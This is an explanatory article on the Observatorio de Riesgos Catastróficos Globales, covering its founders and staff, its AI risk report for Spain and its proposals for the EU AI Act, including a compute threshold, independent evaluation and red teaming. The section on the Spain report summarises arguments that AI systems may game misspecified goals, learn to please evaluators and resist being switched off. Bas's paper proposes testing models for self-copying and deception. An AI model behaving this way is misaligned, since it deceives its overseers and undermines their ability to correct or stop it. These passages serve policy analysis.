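# Who leads the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), and its work on AI policy

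## The founders and the first paid team, up to March 2023

Juan B. García Martínez, a chemical engineer, is the director of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), according to his profile on the funding website Manifund as of June 2026. He started the organisation in 2021 with Jaime Sevilla, an AI researcher, and Ángela María Aristizábal. In March 2023, he and Sevilla made up the board that oversaw its first paid staff.

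ORCG is a small research and policy organisation that works in Spain and Latin America. Its name means "Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks", and until 2023 it was called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG). A global catastrophic risk is an event that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023) includes pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions and giant asteroids among the natural risks, and nuclear war, bioterrorism and new technologies among the human-caused ones.

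Much of ORCG's later work on AI concerns the EU AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The text was still open when ORCG hired its first staff, since the EU institutions did not reach political agreement on it until December 2023. The Act has been in force since August 2024. The European Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments sit) and the Commission settle the final wording of such a law in a closed negotiation called the trilogue. An outside group that tries to influence this negotiation may get a sentence into the law. Governments can also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test products against rules before those rules fully apply. An outside group can try to influence a sandbox too, but at best this affects how officials and companies carry out the law.

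### Why Spanish-speaking countries

ORCG made its fullest case for a regional organisation in its theory of change, a strategy paper it wrote after about nine months of paid work. Most groups that try to reduce global catastrophic risk are in the English-speaking world, and a smaller number are in central and northern Europe. ORCG argued that a new group in a region the others neglect should therefore achieve more for the same effort, because the easy opportunities there are still available. It added that policy proposals have to fit each country's institutions, and that officials listen to people they trust, and building that trust takes time and a local network.

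Work in a neglected region may achieve little if its governments have little power over the risks in question, but ORCG argued that some governments in its region do have such power. Argentina and Uruguay, for instance, might still be able to grow food in a nuclear winter, and Spain contributed to the AI Act. ORCG also argued that if a new team could find this many openings in nine months, many more must remain. That is a fair guess, though the team was counting its own finds. The paper puts the potential reach at 20 countries and some 680 million people. Its emphasis on their common language is imprecise, because Brazil is one of the 20 and its roughly 200 million people speak Portuguese.

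### The pilot in Spain

The founders began much smaller, with one country and no staff. Sevilla (2021) wrote in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* on 1 December 2021 that the three had planned and begun their project "in the last few months". He hoped to use the interest in risk management that the COVID-19 pandemic had prompted. They chose Spain because all three spoke Spanish, two were Spanish and one lived there. They wanted to publish reference material in Spanish and to help the government find and fix gaps in its handling of risk. AI was already among the dangers they wanted the state to have plans for, along with pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and disruption of the food chain.

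All of them had research posts elsewhere. Sevilla was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and Aristizábal at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. García worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to keep people fed after a catastrophe ruins harvests.

García, Sevilla and Aristizabal later described their method so that others could copy it in another country. They went through the organisation chart of every government department, listed 66 public bodies that dealt with risk in a spreadsheet, and cut the list to six. Then they asked for interviews, explaining that these would lead to an article on risk management. Some bodies did not answer at first, but one did, and the founders used that contact to reach others. They suspected that one founder's tie to the University of Cambridge had helped.

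The article became a 27-page report, *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España*, in November 2021. For the report, Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal (2021) interviewed officials at six bodies in Spain's National Civil Protection System, the network of authorities that responds to emergencies. Two were national (the Interior Ministry's civil protection directorate and the armed forces' emergencies unit), two belonged to the regional governments of Madrid and Andalusia, and two to the city halls of Madrid and Seville.

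The founders mainly wanted to know how these bodies decide which risks to prepare for. The choice is largely set by law. A 2015 statute lists the natural and technological risks that require special plans, including forest fires, floods, nuclear accidents and the transport of dangerous goods, and adding to the list requires a change in the law. Regions may add their own plans, as Andalusia has for coastal pollution. Every municipality of more than 20,000 people must have a civil protection team and emergency plans. For any other risk, officials use general plans, under which they call together whichever specialists the emergency seems to need, which in the pandemic included funeral directors as well as doctors.

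Sevilla Molina and colleagues could not work out why the law lists the risks it does. Some of these occur every year, while others, such as tsunamis, last occurred centuries ago. They also found few attempts to anticipate risks that the law does not list. Francisco Manuel Pérez Costa, head of civil protection in Seville, told them that the authorities' preparation was more reactive than proactive, though he thought this was improving.

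Sevilla admitted that this was discouraging for people who wanted governments to plan for things that have never happened. On 29 November 2021 he answered a reader who had asked how open the officials were to planning for global catastrophes. His reply is in the comments under Sevilla, García and Aristizábal's *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants* (2021), an English summary of the report. He thought civil protection would not then consider plans for specific global catastrophes. He said officials cared about resilience but had "no patience for hypotheticals", and the statutory list limited what they could plan for anyway. One senior person did think a plan for solar storms was possible if European countries coordinated it. Sevilla added that officials in other parts of the state, such as the national security system, might think differently. All of this rests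 on six sets of interviews, and the founders warned readers that they were not experts in law or civil protection.

AI hardly came up in the pilot. The closest the report comes is a remark by Agustín Muñoz Martín, then Andalusia's director of civil protection, that cyberattacks were an emerging risk. The pilot gave the founders contacts among emergency managers, who would be useful for work on food and pandemics, but not among the officials who handled digital policy.

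The most concrete result was an invitation from Madrid's city hall to help update its municipal emergency plan, the PEMAM. On 1 December 2021 Sevilla wrote that the founders "will be signing" a collaboration agreement with the city. ORCG described the agreement as signed in a later, undated hiring call, but did not say when it was signed or what the founders had done under it. Their part was probably modest. Sevilla Molina and colleagues noted in their own report that by November 2021 the city had already awarded the contract for the update to ATOS, a multinational consultancy, after a public tender. The Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *PEMAM* (2023) went before the city's governing board on 19 January 2023. The founders do not identify any passage of the plan as theirs in any of these accounts.

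### 2021 or 2023

Sources give two founding dates for the ORCG. Torres, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* that the organisation "emerged in February 2023". The staff directory The Org, however, lists Sevilla as co-founder and interim director since 2021. García also gives 2021 on his Manifund profile, where he names Sevilla as his co-founder but leaves out Aristizábal, although she co-wrote the pilot's report and was one of the three people who planned the project.

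ORCG was founded in 2021, when its three founders started the Spanish pilot. Its first hired team most likely began work in February 2023. The board introduced that team on 3 March, and in its December recap ORCG referred to "nine months of activity", which roughly fits.

ORCG's legal form does not settle its founding date, because a project inside another charity need not have a date of incorporation. At the time of the hiring call, ORCG was still looking for a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a project without charitable status of its own. On its donation page, ORCG describes itself as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a tax-exempt charitable trust in the US state of Maryland.

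### The board and staff of March 2023

Sevilla and colleagues announced a team of seven people who reported to a board of two, Sevilla and García. Sevilla had been director of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research institute that studies the trajectory of AI, since April 2022, and was still an affiliate of CSER. He has a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Aberdeen. García was a research manager at ALLFED, where he studies foods that people could still produce after a catastrophe, such as protein from natural gas and sugar from plant fibre. Aristizábal had moved to ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and now advised the team, as did Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER.

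The announcement names no chief executive. Sevilla calls himself director of ORCG on his personal website, and The Org also lists him as director, so he probably held that role at first. García was director by the end of 2024, when ORCG called him "our director" in its review of the year. Both board members worked elsewhere, so the project coordinator, Jorge Torres Celis, presumably handled much of the daily running.

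| Name | Role in March 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jorge Torres Celis | Project coordinator | Colombian geologist with a master's in earth sciences from UNAM, Mexico's national university; five years in geosciences, including the management of research projects |
| Mónica Ulloa Ruiz | Policy transfer officer | Colombian anthropologist with a master's in social studies of science; more than five years in environmental and social impact studies |
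| Roberto Tinoco | Science diplomat | Colombian lawyer with master's degrees in public law and administration; 11 years in the public sector, in trade, foreign relations, security and defence |
| Claudette Salinas Leyva | Governance research affiliate | Mexican lawyer and researcher; five years in civil society, public policy and human rights; consultant at the United Nations Foundation, where she led a task force on future generations |
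| Guillem Bas Graells | Intern for policy transfer and diplomacy | Spanish specialist in international relations with a master's in security and technology from Bucharest; experience in think tanks |

"Policy transfer" here means turning academic studies into proposals officials can act on. The other two members were Daniela Tiznado, a Mexican food engineer and the second policy transfer officer, and Andrea Castillo Martínez, a Colombian business administrator who ran operations.

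The team had more experience of Latin American public administration and fieldwork than of AI. Four of the seven were Colombian and two were Mexican. Bas was the only Spaniard, and the only one whose biography gave AI governance as a main interest. He was concerned about malicious uses of AI, and about competition that tempts developers to cut back on technical safety. He later led ORCG's work on AI policy, but in March 2023 he was the intern. The person at ORCG who knew the most about AI was a board member who also ran another institute.

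### Three priorities, and money for one

Sevilla and colleagues chose three subjects to begin with, which they called provisional: food supply during a nuclear winter, the detection of epidemics in Latin America, and the regulation of AI in Spain. ORCG had estimated that it needed a further $733,000 for 2023, and the new team had enough money for three months, so it planned to start with a report on food and take up the other two subjects if it received more donations.

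The case for working on food is that a nuclear war, a supervolcano or a large asteroid could throw up enough soot to block sunlight for a long period. Harvests would collapse, and billions of people could starve. Countries that could still feed themselves might also help to relieve shortages elsewhere, so the team looked at Argentina and Uruguay, and at measures such as seaweed farming, moving crops to new areas and building greenhouses quickly. In the hiring call, the interest had been in tropical countries. Vasco Grilo, who commented under the announcement, had estimated where preventing such a food shock would do most for humanity's long-term future, and among Latin American countries he ranked Brazil and Mexico above Argentina. However, he measured the benefit of protecting a country's food supply, while the team was looking for countries that could keep feeding themselves.

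On epidemics, the team drew on the 2021 Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of preparedness that identified prevention and detection as a key priority for the region. They proposed to introduce practices from better-prepared countries and to interest governments in newer methods such as genetic sequencing of wastewater and portable diagnostic units.

AI regulation in Spain made the list because the European Commission had presented the first regulatory sandbox for AI in 2022, with Spain as the testing ground. Sevilla and colleagues saw a chance to influence how Spain, and later the rest of Europe, would implement the AI Act. They added that European rules might affect AI development worldwide, citing Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung's research on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU standards to spread beyond the EU. They also thought the team was well placed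 to reach the Spanish Secretariat for Digitization and Artificial Intelligence.

Each step of this is plausible, but all of them have to hold. The team named no contact at the secretariat, and a research group had no guarantee of a place in a sandbox. A trial of the rules could also do little to change their content, which other people were still writing. The announcement does not mention that Spain would hold the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023, just as negotiations over the AI Act reached their last stage. ORCG stressed this in its theory of change a year later.

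## The AI report for Spain and the proposals for the EU AI Act, 2023 to early 2024

ORCG began its work on AI with the Spanish sandbox. In April 2023 it published *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*, an article with four measures that Spain could try during the pilot, which was to last about three years on a budget of 4.3 million euros. ORCG proposed that independent auditors examine AI systems, that the state learn to detect and test the most powerful ones, that experts attack systems on purpose to find their weaknesses (red teaming), and that the authorities build a database of incidents.

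Detection was the least familiar of these ideas. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. ORCG proposed also considering training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers would tell the authorities about any system above a compute threshold and could sell it only with an auditor's approval. ORCG did not yet suggest a figure for the threshold.

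The article did not cover the amendments that the Parliament and the Council wanted, on the expectation that the provisions it discussed would not change much. A month later, the Parliament's draft had a new Article 28b, with duties for developers of foundation models. These models, such as GPT-4, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models, and ORCG's later proposals for the Act were mostly about them.

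### The report on Spain

*Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España*, dated June 2023, is ORCG's fullest statement on AI from this period. Its six authors are Guillem Bas, Roberto Tinoco, Jaime Sevilla, Jorge Torres, Mónica Ulloa and Daniela Tiznado. Bas, who was an intern in March, is listed first.

The team reviewed strategic research, policy research and official documents, and interviewed 12 people. Eight of them, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, worked at research groups concerned with AI safety, AI governance or other large-scale risks. Another of the eight, Pablo Villalobos, worked at Epoch, which Sevilla directed. None of the 12 came from a company that builds AI models. The team also set out to map the public bodies and other actors around the sandbox, but this part of the report mostly describes whom they interviewed and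 why. They admitted that they had less access to institutions than to experts, because the sandbox had not formally started.

ORCG divided the risks of AI into two groups. Adversarial risks come from an agent, which may be a state, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The report covers three: cyberattacks and other unauthorised access, the development of strategic technologies such as weapons, and the manipulation of users. Structural risks come from using AI on a large scale or in critical roles, and no single agent is responsible for them. In this group ORCG listed lost jobs, economic inequality, the amplification of bias, the difficulty of telling true information from false, and the automation of critical decisions, with nuclear command as the extreme case.

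In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ORCG explained how it chose these groups. It reviewed the literature and asked four outside experts which risks they would point out to EU policymakers. An earlier scheme by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had separated accidents from misuse. ORCG merged the two because a misaligned system and a malicious person might do harm by much the same means. The merger is reasonable as a description, but accidents and misuse need different remedies, so ORCG had to separate them again in its policy proposals. It proposed that audits look for dangers in the system itself, and that red teaming also cover what people might do with it.

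The post lists nine risks, one more than the report's eight. The addition is "defective optimization", in which a system pursues a measurable target at the expense of what people care about, as when a hospital turns away serious cases to improve its figures. The report covers this under automated decisions. ORCG tied each risk to existing evidence because it assumed policymakers would discount speculation. Its founders had found much the same with civil protection officials in 2021. ORCG did not rank the risks, and told a reader who suggested doing so that ranking was outside the scope of the work.

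The report's argument about misaligned AI has three steps. First, developers may fail to specify everything they want, so a system trained to make money on the stock market might manipulate the market. Second, a system may learn a different goal from the intended one, even if it looks right in training. A model that people reward for correct answers might learn to give answers that those people *believe* are correct, and nobody would notice the difference until those people were mistaken about an answer. Third, switching the system off may not be a reliable remedy, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. ORCG supported this last step with an OpenAI experiment in which AI players of hide-and-seek learned to use blocks and ramps without being rewarded for it. The experiment, which ORCG itself called harmless, shows that systems can find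 useful intermediate steps unprompted, but it is weak evidence that they would resist being switched off.

The nine recommendations follow the life of an AI system, with two at the end on what the law should cover.

| Stage | Recommendation | Bodies ORCG named |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Look through the EU's register of AI systems for those trained with more than 1e25 FLOP | AESIA, SEDIA, Barcelona Supercomputing Center, AMETIC |
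| Development | Outside audits for these systems, and stronger internal checks for the rest | AESIA, ENAC, OdiseIA, AI4People |
| Development | Red teaming by a network of independent professionals | AESIA, INCIBE, the military's joint cyber command, ministries |
| Development | Clearer duties to find and reduce risks | AESIA |
| Deployment | Anonymised databases of incidents and of foreseeable risks | AESIA, INCIBE |
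| Deployment | Continued liability for the original developer when others change a system's purpose | AESIA |
| Deployment | A plan for inspecting and withdrawing harmful products | SEDIA |
| Scope | Inclusion of general-purpose systems and foundation models in the Act | None |
| Scope | Guidelines on humanitarian law for military uses of AI | None |

AESIA is Spain's AI supervision agency, SEDIA is the government's digital secretariat, and INCIBE is the national cybersecurity institute. ENAC accredits inspection bodies, AMETIC represents the digital industry, and OdiseIA and AI4People are associations that promote responsible AI. ORCG gave AESIA a role in six of the nine tasks, though the agency did not yet exist in practice. Even so, the detail is the report's main strength, because an official could see which office would do what. For product withdrawals, for example, ORCG modelled its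 proposal on Spain's existing plan for telecommunications equipment and adapted the inspections to AI.

ORCG believed that only GPT-4 had passed the threshold of 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Developers of systems above the threshold would have to register them at least three months before selling them in the EU, a period that Anderljung had suggested in his interview.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who had sat on Spain's AI advisory council, was the most sceptical of the people ORCG interviewed. He thought that a pilot for a regulation that did not yet exist could waste time and money. He also pointed out that a technology can have serious ethical effects however much computing power it uses. ORCG printed these doubts in an appendix but did not answer his objection to the pilot in the main text.

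Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament and another of the 12, wrote a foreword to the report in September 2023, calling it an excellent step towards public awareness of the risks of AI. This shows that ORCG had access to a legislator while the law was still being negotiated. But he did not endorse the compute line or any other recommendation, and most of the foreword is about the Parliament's own position.

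### The paper for the trilogue

Because Spain held the Council presidency, its government led the member states' side in the trilogue, and ORCG now wrote for the negotiators. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), published in October, made six recommendations and gave proposed legal wording for each on the opening page.

Bas began by defining a new category, the frontier model, as a highly capable foundation model, trained with more than a set amount of compute, that could endanger public safety. He took most of this definition from Anderljung and colleagues and added the compute threshold. He suggested an initial threshold of 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the Spain report, and counted seven models above it. Smaller developers would avoid the heaviest duties, and because those duties would apply to so few companies, the law could require more of each.

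Bas admitted that the threshold had several limits. The cost of computing power halves roughly every 30 months. Performance on some individual tasks does not follow compute closely, and on a few it gets worse as compute rises. Narrow systems, such as models that design drugs, can be dangerous with far less compute. He therefore wanted the threshold to be revised regularly and used alongside other benchmarks.

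Bas's second demand was that independent experts test whether a frontier model could cause extreme harm, for instance by copying itself or deceiving people, and whether it tended to do so. They would have to allow for what users might add after release, such as further training or software that lets the model act on its own. He also wanted outside red teams. He thought tests during training were harder to enforce, and proposed them only as good practice.

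The developer would then have to reduce the risks found in these tests to an acceptable level, from design to deployment. Bas pointed to the new "responsible scaling policies", under which a company commits to pause if a model shows dangerous abilities that its safeguards cannot handle. He left the level of diligence required by law to be set in later standards, which was one of the gaps ORCG had criticised in the Act itself.

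His section on deployment criticizes the drafts then under discussion more strongly than his other sections do. He wrote that none of them gave enough weight to what developers must do once a foundation model is on the market. He wanted developers to release models gradually, keep records of use, check who their customers were, and have plans ready to restrict or shut down a model. He also proposed that original developers share liability with the companies that adapt their models. Otherwise, a developer could shed its duties as soon as someone else substantially changed the model.

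Bas proposed an AI Office for enforcement, with its own legal personality and independent of other EU bodies. It would set the thresholds, coordinate evaluations and assess large-scale risks. The Parliament had already proposed such an office, so on this point he was mostly supporting and extending its text.

The last recommendation was not to exempt frontier models for being open source. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take them back or monitor every user, so Bas thought testing before release was even more important for these models. He was willing to exempt smaller open models, since outside researchers use them to find flaws and study how models work.

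### Where to draw the line

A few weeks later, Bas returned to the threshold in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*. By then, the US government had issued an executive order with its own compute thresholds, and the Council presidency had proposed a tier of "very capable foundation models". The negotiators needed a way to decide which models belonged in that tier.

Bas again suggested a threshold of 1e24 FLOP. A table in the note lists nine models above it, from Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan at 1.04e24 to GPT-4 at 2.1e25, and the note gives a total of about ten, from seven organisations. The "seven models" in the October paper may have been a count of developers.

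He preferred compute to other measures because it predicts a model's abilities fairly well and because authorities can check it. There are two ways to work it out. One uses the chips: their number, their top speed, the share of that speed in actual use (usually 30 to 40%) and the training time. Ten thousand chips capable of 1e15 operations a second, running at 35% for 30 days, perform about 9.1e24 FLOP. The other way uses the model's design. For a standard language model, each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) needs about six operations for each token, or piece of text, in training: two to process the text and four to work out the correction. This gives a rule of thumb:

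compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses 6 × 7e10 × 2e12, or about 8.4e23 FLOP, which is below ORCG's threshold. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6.3e24 FLOP, which is well above ORCG's threshold but still below the 1e25 in Article 51 of the final Act. A model of this size crosses ORCG's threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens and the Act's at about 24 trillion, so ORCG would have strictly regulated a wide range of models that the Act does not, based on compute alone.

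Bas wanted a low threshold, 1e24, because a model that seems safe at release can become more capable through better prompts, new tools or further training. He did not want to lower it to 1e23 because that would have brought in about twenty more models, including BLOOM, an open-source project whose makers probably could not have afforded to meet the obligations.

He also advised against putting any numerical threshold in the law. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months, so a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. He proposed a definition that used only high capabilities and a "resource-intensive training process" as criteria, and left the Commission to set the figures.

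### Objections to tiers and thresholds

Companies and governments had several reasons to resist this approach. Some feared that the Parliament's duties for foundation models would be too heavy for small developers. ORCG's tier answered this concern well on the evidence of the time, because no company in ORCG's table was from the EU.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further, arguing in a joint paper that the Act should regulate the uses of AI and not the models themselves, and that developers of foundation models should follow mandatory codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. The French developer Mistral also wanted the law to concentrate on applications. ORCG did not reply to the three governments by name, but two of its arguments apply to their proposal. In the Spain report it held that advanced models carry some risks whatever their intended use. In a later article,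 *The EU AI Act*, Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) warned that if developers define their own duties, competition will tempt some of them to spend too little on precautions. The second argument addresses the proposal more directly, because the three governments also wanted rules and the disagreement was over who should write and enforce them.

Some people who wanted strict rules also objected. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) was written in July for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It opposed separate classes for foundation models and other general-purpose systems, because companies might change how they sell a model to qualify for the class with lighter rules. A compute threshold largely avoids this problem because it does not depend on the business model, but it tempts companies to stop training just below the threshold.

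ORCG partly conceded Baeza-Yates's point that compute does not measure impact. Bas suggested that developers of narrow systems with dangerous uses report the size and nature of their training data, but conceded that the Act might not suit such systems at all. He said auditors could compare a developer's figures with its budget and chip records, and cloud companies could report large training runs. But he conceded that Europe would need help from other governments with enforcement, because most of those cloud companies are outside the EU.

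### What the final Act contains

The text that the negotiators agreed on 9 December imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models.

| Bas's proposal of October 2023 | The final Act |
|---|---|
| A compute threshold, at first 1e24 FLOP | A threshold of 1e25 FLOP |
| Evaluation by independent experts | Developers must evaluate and red-team their models, but may do it themselves |
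| Risk management over the model's whole life | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Control of access, records of use, plans for incidents | Developers must report serious incidents and possible corrections, and secure the model against attack |
| An independent AI Office with legal personality | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| No exemption for open-source frontier models | No exemption for open-source models with systemic risk |

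The Act fully matches Bas's proposal only in the last row. In four of the other rows, it has a weaker version of what he wanted, and its threshold is higher than the one he proposed. The Act also sets the threshold in the text of the law, against his advice, though the Commission may change it.

Bas and colleagues compared the Parliament's draft of May 2023 with proposals in the research literature and listed what was missing under three headings. On reporting, they found a basis for a duty to notify the authorities of large training runs, but no clear duty. On assessment, the draft named the right methods but did not clearly make them compulsory. On control after release, it lacked important requirements. The journal *Inteligencia Artificial* published their article on 5 January 2024, four weeks after the political agreement, so it was already out of date as a description of the law.

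The final Act deals with much of the list. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must now evaluate its model. Control after release is still the weakest of the three. Developers must report incidents, but the Act has no general requirement to check customers or keep records of how people use a model. The Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can meet their duties, came later.

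### ORCG's claim to have contributed

In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, apparently written between February and April 2024, ORCG said it was pleased to have "contributed with information" to the formula that ties duties to criteria such as compute. This modest claim may well be true, since ORCG had written a note on this question at the relevant time, while Spain chaired the Council. But the retrospective names no official who used the note, identifies no meeting or passage in a negotiating text, and links only to ORCG's own papers.

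The content of the Act does not settle the matter. It uses the Spain report's figure of 1e25, which ORCG had since replaced with a lower one, but anyone who wanted a round number that singled out GPT-4 in 2023 would have arrived at the same figure. The Act's wording is closer to other people's proposals. Article 51 refers to "high impact capabilities", and in November 2023 the Spanish presidency had proposed a category of "high-impact foundation models" that could spread systemic risks. In July, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, had already suggested a class of "systemic foundation models", with compute as one of the measures.

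Other parts of ORCG's programme had also been proposed before October. In July, Brakel and Uuk had asked for outside assessment, customer checks and an AI Office, and Bas cited them on the checks. Uuk had also been one of the 12 people ORCG interviewed for the Spain report. These groups read and advised one another, so it is hard to credit any one of them with an idea. ORCG most likely added detail and support to proposals that better-placed people were already making. Sevilla may have contributed more through Epoch, which published estimates of training compute that ORCG used for its own list and that anyone else could use.

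The threshold has not changed since. Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance services, keeps a copy of Article 51 under the title *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. In November 2026 it still had the figure of 1e25, with a note that the text was unchanged since its adoption. Bas's reason for not fixing a number applies here. If algorithms kept improving at the rates he cited, developers could after three years reach the same performance with between 7 and 150 times less compute. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In Spain, where ORCG had hoped to influence how officials apply the Act, the government approved a first draft of a national AI law in March 2025.

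## Work for Latin American governments and later AI projects, 2023 to 2026

Around the end of 2023, ORCG wrote in its theory of change that legislators had adopted several of its proposals for the AI Act, a bolder claim than it made in its later, cautious retrospective on the Act. It presented the adopted proposals and a chapter for an Argentine disaster plan as the first results of a method it wanted to use across Latin America.

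### From report to policy

ORCG expects a report to become policy in five steps. First, its staff use a favourable moment to bring a risk to officials' attention. Second, they explain the risk, because many officials do not know what a global catastrophic risk is. Third, the government includes the risk and ORCG's proposals in a law or national plan. Fourth, ORCG follows up so that the government carries it out. Finally, ORCG hopes other countries will copy the measure.

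ORCG writes its long reports first, partly to teach its own team a new subject and to find openings, and then condenses them into short recommendations for officials. It also publishes in academic journals, partly because this makes officials more likely to take it seriously. To choose countries, it scores them in decision matrices, consults experts and looks for political will in its meetings with officials.

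This is a sensible order of work, but ORCG controls only the first two steps. The rest depend on governments, which change. ORCG also set no measure for any step, so it is hard to tell whether officials who attended a workshop on a risk have understood it.

### The report on Latin America

ORCG's *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales*, which it announced in January 2024, covers Brazil and Latin America's 18 Spanish-speaking countries, including Cuba and the Dominican Republic. Its first three authors, Claudette Salinas, Mónica Ulloa and Guillem Bas, contributed equally. The other four are Roberto Tinoco, Jorge Torres, Jaime Sevilla and Juan García. The team reviewed national disaster plans and regional agreements, and interviewed people from UN agencies, regional bodies and foreign research groups. They concentrated on AI, biological risks and a sudden loss of sunlight, which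 they thought scientists and politicians had neglected.

The paper listed disaster plans for 15 of the 19 countries, though Honduras's plan had expired in 2019 and Guatemala's in 2022. Only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay mentioned epidemics in their plans, and only briefly. No country had a specific plan for feeding people after a loss of sunlight. Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru led a regional index of AI governance, but none had included AI in its risk planning.

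ORCG attributed these gaps to a preference for dangers that are familiar, domestic and near in time. Costa Rica, for example, planned for a new danger only after it had struck. In 2022 a cyberattack hit about thirty of its public institutions, the government declared an emergency, and the national emergency commission then had to draw up a plan.

Citing several studies, ORCG argued that an extra dollar does more good against some rare catastrophes than in ordinary risk management. An emergency manager in the region could still fairly defend the usual priorities, since 1,534 disasters affected 190 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2000 and 2022, and an index of global catastrophic risk ranks the region third safest.

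However, ORCG also described protection from a global catastrophe as a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. Spending that is worthwhile for humanity may not be worthwhile for a single ministry that also has to deal with floods. ORCG proposed an international fund to which countries would contribute according to their means. This would help, but it requires the cooperation that is lacking now.

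The report has 19 proposals, six of them general. The main general proposal is that each country adopt a standard, public method for assessing national risks, with global catastrophes included from the start. ORCG also wanted ministries to be responsible for the risks in their own fields, the national risk agency to supervise the ministries, and an independent commission to audit the result. ORCG took this design from work by Toby Ord and colleagues on the United Kingdom.

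### What ORCG asked governments to do about AI

ORCG's first proposal on AI was that every country adopt both legislation and a national strategy or plan that recognise the risks of developing and using AI. Governments could start from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, as Argentina, Costa Rica and Uruguay had done. Each country would also give one public body the main responsibility for AI. This could be a department of the technology ministry, a state agency or a national office, and its risk assessments would feed into the national risk process. There was already an opening for this in Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, whose governments had said they meant to explore risks from science and technology in later versions of their plans.

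Countries with the research or infrastructure to help develop AI would have to apply strict standards of safety, reliability and robustness to model training on their territory. ORCG thought Uruguay might be one of these countries, because it led the regional AI index in research and development and had attracted investment from Microsoft and Google in 2023. But ORCG did not repeat its main demands from the EU negotiations here, which were a compute threshold and testing of models by independent experts.

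The second proposal was to monitor how people and institutions adopt AI. ORCG thought this was easiest in the public sector, above all in critical infrastructure. If a health service used AI to shorten its waiting lists, officials would keep checking that the system did not lead to discrimination. If an electricity grid used AI, they would make sure the system could withstand cyberattacks and unexpected changes in its surroundings. In the private sector, market authorities would inspect products and tell the supplier to correct or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk. Governments would also track how automation affected unemployment and inequality.

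Third, ORCG wanted Latin American countries to participate actively in AI work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G20 and the United Nations. They could then influence rules that others might impose on them, and draw on shared expertise. ORCG cited as a precedent the Belén Communiqué of February 2023, a regional call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In the report, ORCG said that every country in the region had joined, but in its theory of change it correctly allowed for exceptions, one of which was Nicaragua.

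These proposals are reasonable but much less specific than those for Spain, where ORCG had named an office for almost every task. ORCG had warned in its theory of change that generic recommendations can be ineffective or harmful, yet it gave 19 countries the same three proposals, although Brazil and Honduras are in very different positions on AI. The report is more useful as a survey of what governments have left out of their plans.

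A new edition in 2024 had a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico and a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders. ORCG said it drew "significant media attention". That year El Heraldo covered the report, El País published an opinion article on preventing global catastrophes, and El Tiempo interviewed García. Such publicity helps with the first of the five steps. ORCG did not report that any government had changed a plan because of the new edition.

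### Food in Argentina after a nuclear war

ORCG has made more progress in Argentina, through a study of food supply with ALLFED, the research group where García works. Xia and colleagues had estimated that Argentina would keep fairly good conditions for feeding its people, but those conditions did not guarantee that it could. According to ORCG's summary of the resulting journal article, Argentina could face a national famine, but if it adapted its food system in time, it could feed itself and still export significant amounts to its neighbours.

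ORCG's recommendations for how the region could adapt still include the team's original ideas, such as seaweed farming and simple greenhouses, as well as the industrial foods that García studies. People would also eat crops that now go to animals or biofuel, and governments would ration food and reduce waste. Subsidies would keep food affordable and let farmers cover their costs.

Much depends on whether Argentina makes these changes in time. ORCG warned that a break in international supply chains could quickly reduce production in every country, and that governments might hoard food. Argentina would therefore have to make many of the changes while fuel, fertiliser and spare parts were running short. The study is good evidence that preparation could help a lot, but it can't be used to predict how a government would behave in such a crisis.

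Argentina's disaster plan ended in 2023, and the government was preparing a new one for 2024 to 2030. Torres, Ulloa and colleagues reported that a commission working on the new plan had included ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes in its working manual. They described the chapter as an internal government document, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

This falls somewhere between the second and third steps of ORCG's scheme. Officials were interested enough to use the text, but they used it in a working manual, which is only preparation for a plan. At the end of 2024, ORCG said it was still working to get its advice on food into the plans of several South American governments. It did not say that Argentina's finished plan had kept the chapter.

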